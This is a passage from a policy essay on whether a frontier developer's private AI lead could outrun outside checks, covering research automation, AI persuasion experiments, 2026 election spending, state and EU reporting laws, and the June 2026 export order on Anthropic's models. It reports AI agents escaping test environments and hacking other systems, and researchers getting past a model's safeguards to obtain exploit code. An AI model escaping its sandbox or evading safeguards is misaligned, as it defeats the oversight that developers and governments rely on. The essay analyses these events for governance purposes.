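
Eth and Davidson think that *r* may well be above one, judging by how much past research effort has improved algorithms. This evidence is less reliable than it looks because companies hired more researchers and bought far more chips over the same period, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips, making the estimate too high. The value of *r* could also fall as the best ideas run out. Any explosion must eventually end, because there is a limit to how much intelligence a given set of chips can produce.

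Automation could still be dangerous with a value below one. A company that suddenly replaced a thousand human researchers with the equivalent of a hundred thousand would make a great deal of progress before diminishing returns slowed it down. If a rival were six months away from the same step, the leader would have six months of faster progress. That burst might be enough to outpace outside checks, even though it would never become an explosion.

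Anthropic takes the possibility of diminishing returns seriously but does not expect them soon. It allows that its rising curves may be S-curves, which flatten after a period of rapid growth, or that research judgement may not improve with more training. It says it has not yet seen any of its measures begin to flatten, but this is weak evidence against a later slowdown, because an S-curve looks exponential until it does.

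### The shortage of chips for experiments

The strongest reason to doubt an explosion from software alone is that AI researchers learn mainly by running experiments, which need chips. Without chips for experiments, even a million brilliant agents couldn't tell which of their ideas work. Some of these experiments have to be big, because many ideas that help a small model fail on a large one.

OpenAI's own researchers seem to be limited by computing power. EconoTimes reports a survey that asked them what they would hypothetically give up to keep the best coding agents. The median researcher would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount, so they were willing to lose a larger share of their colleagues than of their computing power. In August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure research systems, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by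 trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers quickly moved most of those chips to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline, which suggests that chips are scarce.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of limit. In a simple version that gives chips and labour equal weight, the pace of progress is

Y = (½C^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *C* is the computing power for experiments and *H* is the research labour, both human and artificial. Both start at one, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative and the company has a fixed number of chips, the pace of research has a ceiling, however much labour is added. That ceiling is twice the original pace if ρ is −1, four times if it is −0.5 and 32 times if it is −0.2. If ρ is zero or above, there is no ceiling. People who agree that chips are a bottleneck could therefore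 still disagree about whether AI research could go twice as fast or thirty times as fast.

Nobody knows the right value with confidence, for the same reason that *r* is hard to estimate. There is good reason to think labour can replace a fair amount of computing power. Agents can check code for bugs before an expensive run, stop a failing run early, and get more information from results the company already has. If they find a way to train models with a third of the computing power, the company can run three times as many experiments of a given size on the same chips. That gain is smaller if useful experiments keep growing along with the models.

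METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress doubled without faster growth in its training computing power, so the supply of chips has not yet held the company to its old pace. But the findings do not show that progress could continue with a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic was adding chips throughout and even the pessimistic end of the formula allows a doubling. OpenAI's record is limited in the same way. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown a lot.

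### Slow stages and research judgement

A stage that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole research loop can run. A ten-week research project might involve four weeks of coding, three of waiting for experiments and three of deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes 6.5 weeks, about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

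Human review could be one bottleneck. Anthropic points out that if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit how fast the work goes. It has already given part of the job to an automated Claude reviewer. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website before they reached users, had it reviewed every change. A company could also remove this bottleneck by checking less. A developer in a hurry could choose to shorten or skip other slow stages too, including safety testing and any waiting period it has agreed to.

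Training is harder to speed up. A large run can take months, and the new model cannot help with research until the run is finished. But a company can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten runs. If a training method becomes four times as efficient, a model that used to take four months could take one on the same chips, although the company would then have less of that gain left to make the model more capable. The company can also improve an existing model by training it further or giving it better tools, without waiting for a new one.

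Judgement about what to work on may be the most important slow stage. Anthropic says that Claude remains far behind people at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising a dead end. If most progress depends on these skills, automating everything else will help much less than the figures for code suggest. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well.

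Anthropic also has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the test favours the models because it includes only moments when the person's choice was known to be poor. A Claude judge may also be biased towards Claude's suggestions. The rise is more informative than either figure alone, but it concerns only the next step in an investigation, a much smaller decision than what a laboratory should study for the next year.

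Together, these limits make the fastest forecasts in the table doubtful, at least by the dates given. They are much weaker evidence against a developer improving its models two or three times as fast as before. At three times the old pace, by the earlier arithmetic, a six-month delay leaves outsiders behind in efficiency by a factor of 5.2 instead of 1.7.

### Why outsiders might not notice

A developer that sped up its research through software alone would not have to order more chips, build a data centre or hire anyone. From the outside, a data centre answering customers' questions looks much like one running research agents, and the company can switch chips between the two uses. It could also keep releasing slightly better models at the usual intervals while its internal models pulled further ahead. Customers might notice higher prices or tighter usage limits, but ordinary demand could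 explain those too.

Some evidence of automation does reach the public. Epoch AI used an AI judge to estimate how many hours of effort each day's work represented for 41 contributors to OpenAI's Codex. The share of days representing at least 24 hours of effort rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that agents were doing more of the work. But Codex is a product, and the code that trains OpenAI's private models might show a different pattern.

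Outsiders depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released a chart of the company's pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, and its loss measures how well the model predicts text; lower values are better. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's curve and said that labs rarely share this kind of data. He also explained that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could make rapid progress at that stage while its loss curve looked ordinary.

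In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to track more direct measures: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures would be far more useful to a regulator than a count of chips, but they all come from inside the company. OpenAI has likewise called for laboratories to publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, but has not given a date for its own next update.

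Even an assessor inside the company may struggle to tell what is happening. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine them. Its baseline period ended in October 2025, and it published its estimate in November 2026. Outsiders therefore waited about a year for an independent measurement of a speed-up that may have been under way for much of that time, although Anthropic published some of its own figures in the meantime.

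## How a lead could be turned into influence over politics and regulation

Faster research gives a company better models, but to influence politics it has to change what voters, legislators, regulators or judges do. Large companies already pay lawyers, lobbyists and advertising agencies to attempt this, and anyone can get help from a public model. The political value of a private model is therefore what it adds beyond those professionals and public models.

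### Drafting against a deadline

A few clauses can decide whether a law restrains anyone. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* compares two versions of a Massachusetts bill on frontier AI safety. Anthropic endorsed one that required independent testing of models every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed one without those provisions. Legislators with few staff may welcome ready-made text. With a strong private model, a company could draft a bill to fit each state's existing law and rewrite it overnight whenever an opponent proposed an amendment.

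Public consultations have deadlines too. In an invented example, a regulator proposes requiring developers to report what they use their unreleased models for, and gives the public eight weeks to comment. An advocacy group assigns three people to its response and a developer assigns thirty, all working 40 hours a week. A useful point, with evidence and proposed wording, takes five hours to prepare with the best public model and two hours with the developer's private one.

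| Who comments (invented case) | Model | Hours per point | Points in eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy group, 3 people | Public | 5 | 192 |
| Developer, 30 people | Public | 5 | 1,920 |
| Developer, 30 people | Private | 2 | 4,800 |

Most of the developer's advantage comes from money, which pays for a larger staff. The larger staff lets it make ten times as many points as the group, and the private model multiplies that number by only two and a half.

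But ten officials then have to assess the comments, spending two hours on each point. The developer's submission would take them just under 10 weeks if the developer had used the public model, and 24 weeks if it had used the private one. The officials cannot stop reading, because American agencies have to respond to significant comments and a court can overturn a rule if they ignore one. Using the private model therefore adds more than three months to *A*, the time that others need to act in the timing condition, even if the submission persuades nobody.

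The regulator could limit the length of submissions, group similar points or use AI itself. To finish in under 10 weeks again, it would have to cut the time per point from two hours to 48 minutes. A public model could also be used to flood a consultation, so a private one might be more useful for finding a single legal flaw that everyone else has missed. A model that can prove hard theorems may be good at this, although no software can check a legal argument the way Lean checks a proof.

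The same flaw could be grounds for a lawsuit. AI can shorten the weeks lawyers spend preparing a case, but the court will still hear it on its own timetable. The wait helps the developer if the judge suspends the rule in the meantime, and otherwise hurts it.

### Planning a campaign

To plan a lobbying campaign, a company must work out who will make the decision, what they care about and whom they trust. Consultants do this from experience and limited reading. AI agents could read every legislator's speeches and voting record, predict how each would react to an argument, and revise the plan every evening after the day's meetings. For public relations, they could write hundreds of versions of an advertisement and test them on small audiences.

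It is hard to know how much better a private model would be at influencing politics, because the benchmarks used to estimate the model access gap do not test it. Campaigns take months to produce a result, and even then it may be unclear which meeting changed a vote, so there is little feedback to train a model on. Anthropic says that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals and recognising dead ends, which a political strategist has to do well. Some of the most useful information about politicians is what their colleagues say in private, which a company gets by hiring people who have known them for years.

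### What the persuasion experiments found

The evidence about persuasion is much better. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Each participant talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible.

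The experiments also suggest how much a stronger model would add. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older, weaker version of GPT-4o. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

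These results mean persuasive AI is hard to contain, because someone with only a small open-weight model can also have it. For the same reason, they weaken the case that a developer's private lead would give it a large advantage in persuasion. A developer could still find a much better training method and keep it secret, but using that method would not require the world's strongest model.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policy, using the same 0 to 100 scale and a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters who took part had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had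 paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, coached or not, was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI was on average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

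The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims predicted a conversation's effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Public models already write faster than anyone can read, which is another reason to doubt that a private model would add much.

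In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group, and an AI increased them by about 21 pence. So AI can persuade people to give money as well as to change a survey answer, although the sums were tiny.

Much of the effect faded with time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their later participants again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation.

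As a rough estimate from the 2025 trend, a private model trained with ten times the compute of the best public one would move opinion by 1.6 points more than the public one. If that extra effect faded as much as the AI's effect did in the later experiments, about 0.2 points would remain after ten months. These estimates could be too low for the unreleased models of late 2026, which are far stronger than the models the trend is based on.

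### Voters, officials and the problem of reach

Neither series of experiments measured votes. A person who moves from 30 to 42 on a question about immigration may still vote for the same party, and someone who changes their mind may not vote at all. The fading of the effects would matter less if a campaign could reach people in the week before an election. For a million voters to have conversations of 14 minutes, the median in the later opinion experiments, the AI would need to run for about 233,000 hours in total, which a large developer could manage. But getting voters to talk would be difficult, since the participants were paid volunteers and most voters would probably close the chat window.

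Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and that a developer could influence public debate by deciding which positions its models will argue for. This would give it an advantage over every campaign that used its models, even if the campaigns all had equal access. But anyone could compare the answers a public model gave to different people or questions. A private model is more useful for work that outsiders never see.

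The experiments did not test officials either. A minister might be harder to persuade than a survey volunteer, because civil servants and opposing lobbyists will have prepared counterarguments. But an official may have to decide the next morning, before any effect has faded, and a company needs to persuade only a few officials. A lobbyist could also consult a private model before or during a meeting, so the official would never have to agree to talk with an AI. The model's speed advantage would then mostly disappear, because the lobbyist has to speak at human speed. The lobbyist would still be better prepared, but the experiments, in which strangers typed to each other, give little idea of how much that preparation would help.

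### Money in the 2026 elections

A developer with a very profitable model could also fund political campaigns. In the United States, super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterm elections for Congress.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's page tracking the network's finances.

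The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go towards elections.

Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Counts of each side's share vary. Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million to Leading the Future's network. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) gives $27.9 million for the side that favours light regulation and $44.4 million for groups that want more safety rules or oppose the industry on populist grounds. By that count, the industry's critics outspent its defenders, although some of the critics' money also came from the industry.

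The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, by Sledge's count. Bores lost, as Leading the Future had wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", lost the race for a Senate seat in South Carolina. Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million supporting her, more than it spent on any other competitive general election race.

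Claims about how often a super PAC backs the winner can be very misleading, because they can include races its candidates were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future is modelled. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives a first tally for crypto and AI groups combined, in which their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election.

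A super PAC can still have influence if politicians fear it. According to a news story reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, earlier crypto spending helped produce a law on stablecoins, digital currencies that hold a fixed value. A politician who has watched a network spend millions against a colleague might quietly drop a bill, and the election results would not show it. Appearing wealthy helps a super PAC inspire this fear. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee, also called Leading the Future, reported receipts of $50.1 million in its filing. The larger figure includes affiliates, one of which does not have to name its donors.

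The 2026 midterms probably made politicians less afraid of AI money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races as Democrats won control of Congress. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

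Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million unspent, so a shortage of money did not hold it back. A developer whose private model made it much richer could have given more, but more advertisements might only have reminded voters who was paying for them. Money could matter more on a larger scale. In an essay from January, Amodei warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" that would give a few people outsize political influence. Angelo (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* that Amodei and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth because of this concern. A fortune in the trillions could pay for think tanks, newspapers and university departments for decades. That spending would influence politics more slowly than an election campaign, but voters would find it much harder to punish.

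### Expertise and the dispute over open-weight models

Officials often have to learn about an industry from the companies they regulate. This dependence can be unusually strong with frontier AI, because the developer's staff may be the only people who have used the model. Governments also rely on developers for defence work and testing. When Axios wrote about the Massachusetts bill, the United States had no detailed safety standards for AI models, and officials were still working out what such standards should contain. Altman was due to meet lawmakers and the White House the following week to discuss OpenAI's upcoming releases.

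An official at such a meeting cannot try out a model that only OpenAI has. The company can take advantage of this without lying, by choosing which results to present or by describing the dangers that its own products handle well and leaving out others. A better private model would increase this advantage, because outsiders would have less experience of anything like it and the company could use it to prepare a convincing case. Rival companies and campaign groups cannot get the same knowledge just by spending money.

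OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and people close to them fund opposing super PACs, but both companies have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amodei argues that once a company has published a model's parameters, it can no longer cut off access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. OpenAI has also warned about distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another company's model. US officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models.

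David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say safety rules could protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they were meant to restrain. Companies that sell access to closed models stand to gain, because a business that can no longer download a model will have to pay for access to one. Researchers would lose models they can freely study and modify.

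OpenAI answers that it considers open source part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. It also has an open model. A spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and that it strengthened the case for a system that lets the US evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI has not explained how open models would fit into this framework, so it is hard to tell how much openness the framework would allow.

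Amodei gave a more general answer in a February interview, before this dispute, which Angelo quotes: "Warning about risks is not in our commercial interest." That is plausible when Anthropic warns about its own models, since such warnings may frighten customers away, but much less convincing when it warns about competitors' models.

Anthropic's support for the stricter Massachusetts bill is better evidence in the company's favour, because the bill would have exposed it to regular outside tests and lawsuits. Critics could reply that even strict rules help a large company, which can afford such tests more easily than a small one. But the financial interest does not make the safety argument wrong, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. An official would have to judge separately how dangerous a particular model is and whether the proposed rule does more to prevent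 harm than to prevent competition. Independent experts can help with both questions if they have access to comparable models. If only the developer has such a model, the official has to take much of the developer's case on trust.

### No reported use of an unreleased model

The companies and their allies have influenced politics in 2026 through donations, advertisements, endorsements and warnings to policymakers. White, Stan, Sledge and Axios do not report that any developer used an unreleased model for this. Their reporting shows that people in the industry want political influence and will pay for it, but it does not show that a private lead has yet helped them get it.

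This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. Reporters can find a donation in a public filing, but the filing would not show whether AI agents helped to plan a campaign. Stix and colleagues quote an international report on AI safety: "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". It would not be surprising if Anthropic's policy staff had used Mythos Preview for ordinary drafting before the public could buy a similar model. Such routine use would be very different from a secret plan to gain power, but it could still give the company an advantage over everyone who had to answer its arguments with an older model.

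### Whether capability becomes power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known general reason to doubt that a lead in capabilities would turn into political influence. It distinguishes what an AI system can do from the power to change the world, and argues that a new technology affects the world only as fast as people and institutions adopt it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. On this view, a developer with a highly capable private model would still have to wait for elections and court hearings, comply with the law and earn the trust of the people it wanted to influence. Anything that required construction or manufacturing would take even longer.

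However, persuasion, advice and drafting require very little physical work. A company can write a bill without rebuilding a factory, and its lobbyists can use the draft the same day. People who already trust the company may act on its advice quickly. The delays that held back electricity are therefore a weaker guide to these activities than to robots or power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 experiments come close to testing this prediction but do not settle it. AI easily beat professional canvassers at raising donations, but giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity costs very little, and many people are glad to do it. The result does not show that AI could persuade a senator to support a bill that could end her career.

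The elections also support the objection. Well-funded campaigns with professional strategists failed to overcome public hostility to data centres, and faster writing would not obviously have helped. The slow step was people deciding whom to believe. Considering ten times as many arguments from a model would have taken more of voters' attention, which was already scarce.

But slow institutions also restrain regulators. A developer that is already free to use its best model internally needs only to stop or delay new rules to keep doing so, and most political systems make that easier than passing them. In the invented consultation, the developer used its private model to gain more than 14 extra weeks without changing anyone's mind. That is longer than the average lead of Anthropic's internal models over its public ones in 2026, which was about two months. A developer could use the time to build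 a better model while the regulator was still finishing a rule about the old one.

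## What governments can see and stop

To restrain a developer's private use of a model, a government has to know that the model exists, know what the company is doing with it, understand what that use could lead to, and have a way to make the company stop. A government can have one of these abilities without the others. In June 2026, the US government cut off customers' access to the strongest model on the market within hours, but no federal law required the developer to report what its own staff did with the same model.

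### What developers must report about internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal use mainly through confidential summaries that developers write themselves. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

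A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that uses a model in-house for six months before releasing it can therefore wait six months to publish, and a company that never releases the model never has to publish.

Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Developers write these frameworks themselves, but the state can fine them for breaking their own rules. Every three months, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, unless they tell the office in writing that they have chosen another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through records requests. According to an analysis from the California State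 Assembly, late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes most of the ways a developer's lead could let it outpace outside checks. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition would not cover an executive who used an obedient model to plan a campaign against a regulator. A company also would not have to report that a private model had doubled the pace of its research.

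New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It also requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The deadlines and fines differ. The table draws on the text of California's law and, for New York, on the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

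| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

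California and New York both require incident reports to indicate whether internal use was involved. New York's office can also make its own rules, so it may be able to ask for more than California does.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to another law firm's note, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

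Even a punctual quarterly summary can reach the state after a model's public release. If staff start using a model at a random point in a three-month reporting cycle and the company releases it two months later, roughly Anthropic's average gap in 2026, this will happen one time in three. The fines are also unlikely to deter developers. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and Anthropic gave up billions by withholding Mythos Preview. SB 53 also gives California no power to order a company to stop using a model.

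The European Union's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross that threshold.

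It is much less clear how far the Act covers internal use. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market or into service. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that help courts interpret the Act, also excludes a developer's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model used only for research fits that description, but the Commission could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

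The research exemption may soon be tested. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If it covers tests in which agents broke into other organisations' systems, it would almost certainly cover a model that quietly writes training code in-house.

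### What government testers can learn

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) puts CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, around a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. CAISI has still completed more than 40 evaluations, and it has agreements to test models before release with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

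An executive order of 2 June 2026 tried to build on these arrangements. President Trump told agencies to develop classified benchmarks and a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly avoids compulsory licensing, and Mills attributes this to David Sacks's worry about regulatory capture by the biggest labs. Classifying the benchmarks may keep dangerous details from attackers, but it also prevents legislators and rival companies from knowing what standard a model has to meet.

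Thirty days is short, given how much METR was still unsure of after eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The framework is also tied to release, so a company can avoid it by keeping a model in-house. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so they can test each model and its safeguards before a broad release. Anthropic could avoid this too by keeping a model in-house. Officials would learn a lot from such tests about a model's hacking ability, but probably little about how much it speeds up AI research or how well it could draft a bill.

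Officials can also test a model and still disagree about how dangerous it is. The US and UK governments both reviewed Claude Fable 5 before its release, according to the think tank CEPA. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the two governments, outside organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department restricted the model as a threat to national security. Anthropic says CAISI, part of the same department, later agreed that both the original and revised safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

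### The export order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Soon afterwards, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

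The two sides disagree about what happened next. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic says officials gave no details in their first call and asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes. A senior official says Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough and claimed that Amodei was away at a wellness retreat. The source denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

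At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. The 90 minutes applied to the earlier request, and only Anthropic's side has described them.

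Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality, so it shut off both models for all of them that night. Customers could still use older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made the disruption caused by the order obvious.

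Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company, privately and without warning, that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment, but Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this one as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

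The government began to back down after two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes the terms of a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments or circumstances change. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government dedicated research teams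 and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research.

### The dispute over motives

The public evidence of a serious security flaw is weak. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the small and much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit code as Fable. But officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. When Rasser wrote about the case in late July, it was still unclear whether any third party had validated the technical claims.

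A flaw in Fable's safeguards also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to approved partners. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a possible reason, citing a person familiar with the matter who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this in their conversations about the order. An official also told Mills that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which suggests a broader fear of what the model could do.

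Others suspected that the export order was retaliation for an earlier quarrel, which Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Anthropic had sought to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable hacking skills, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

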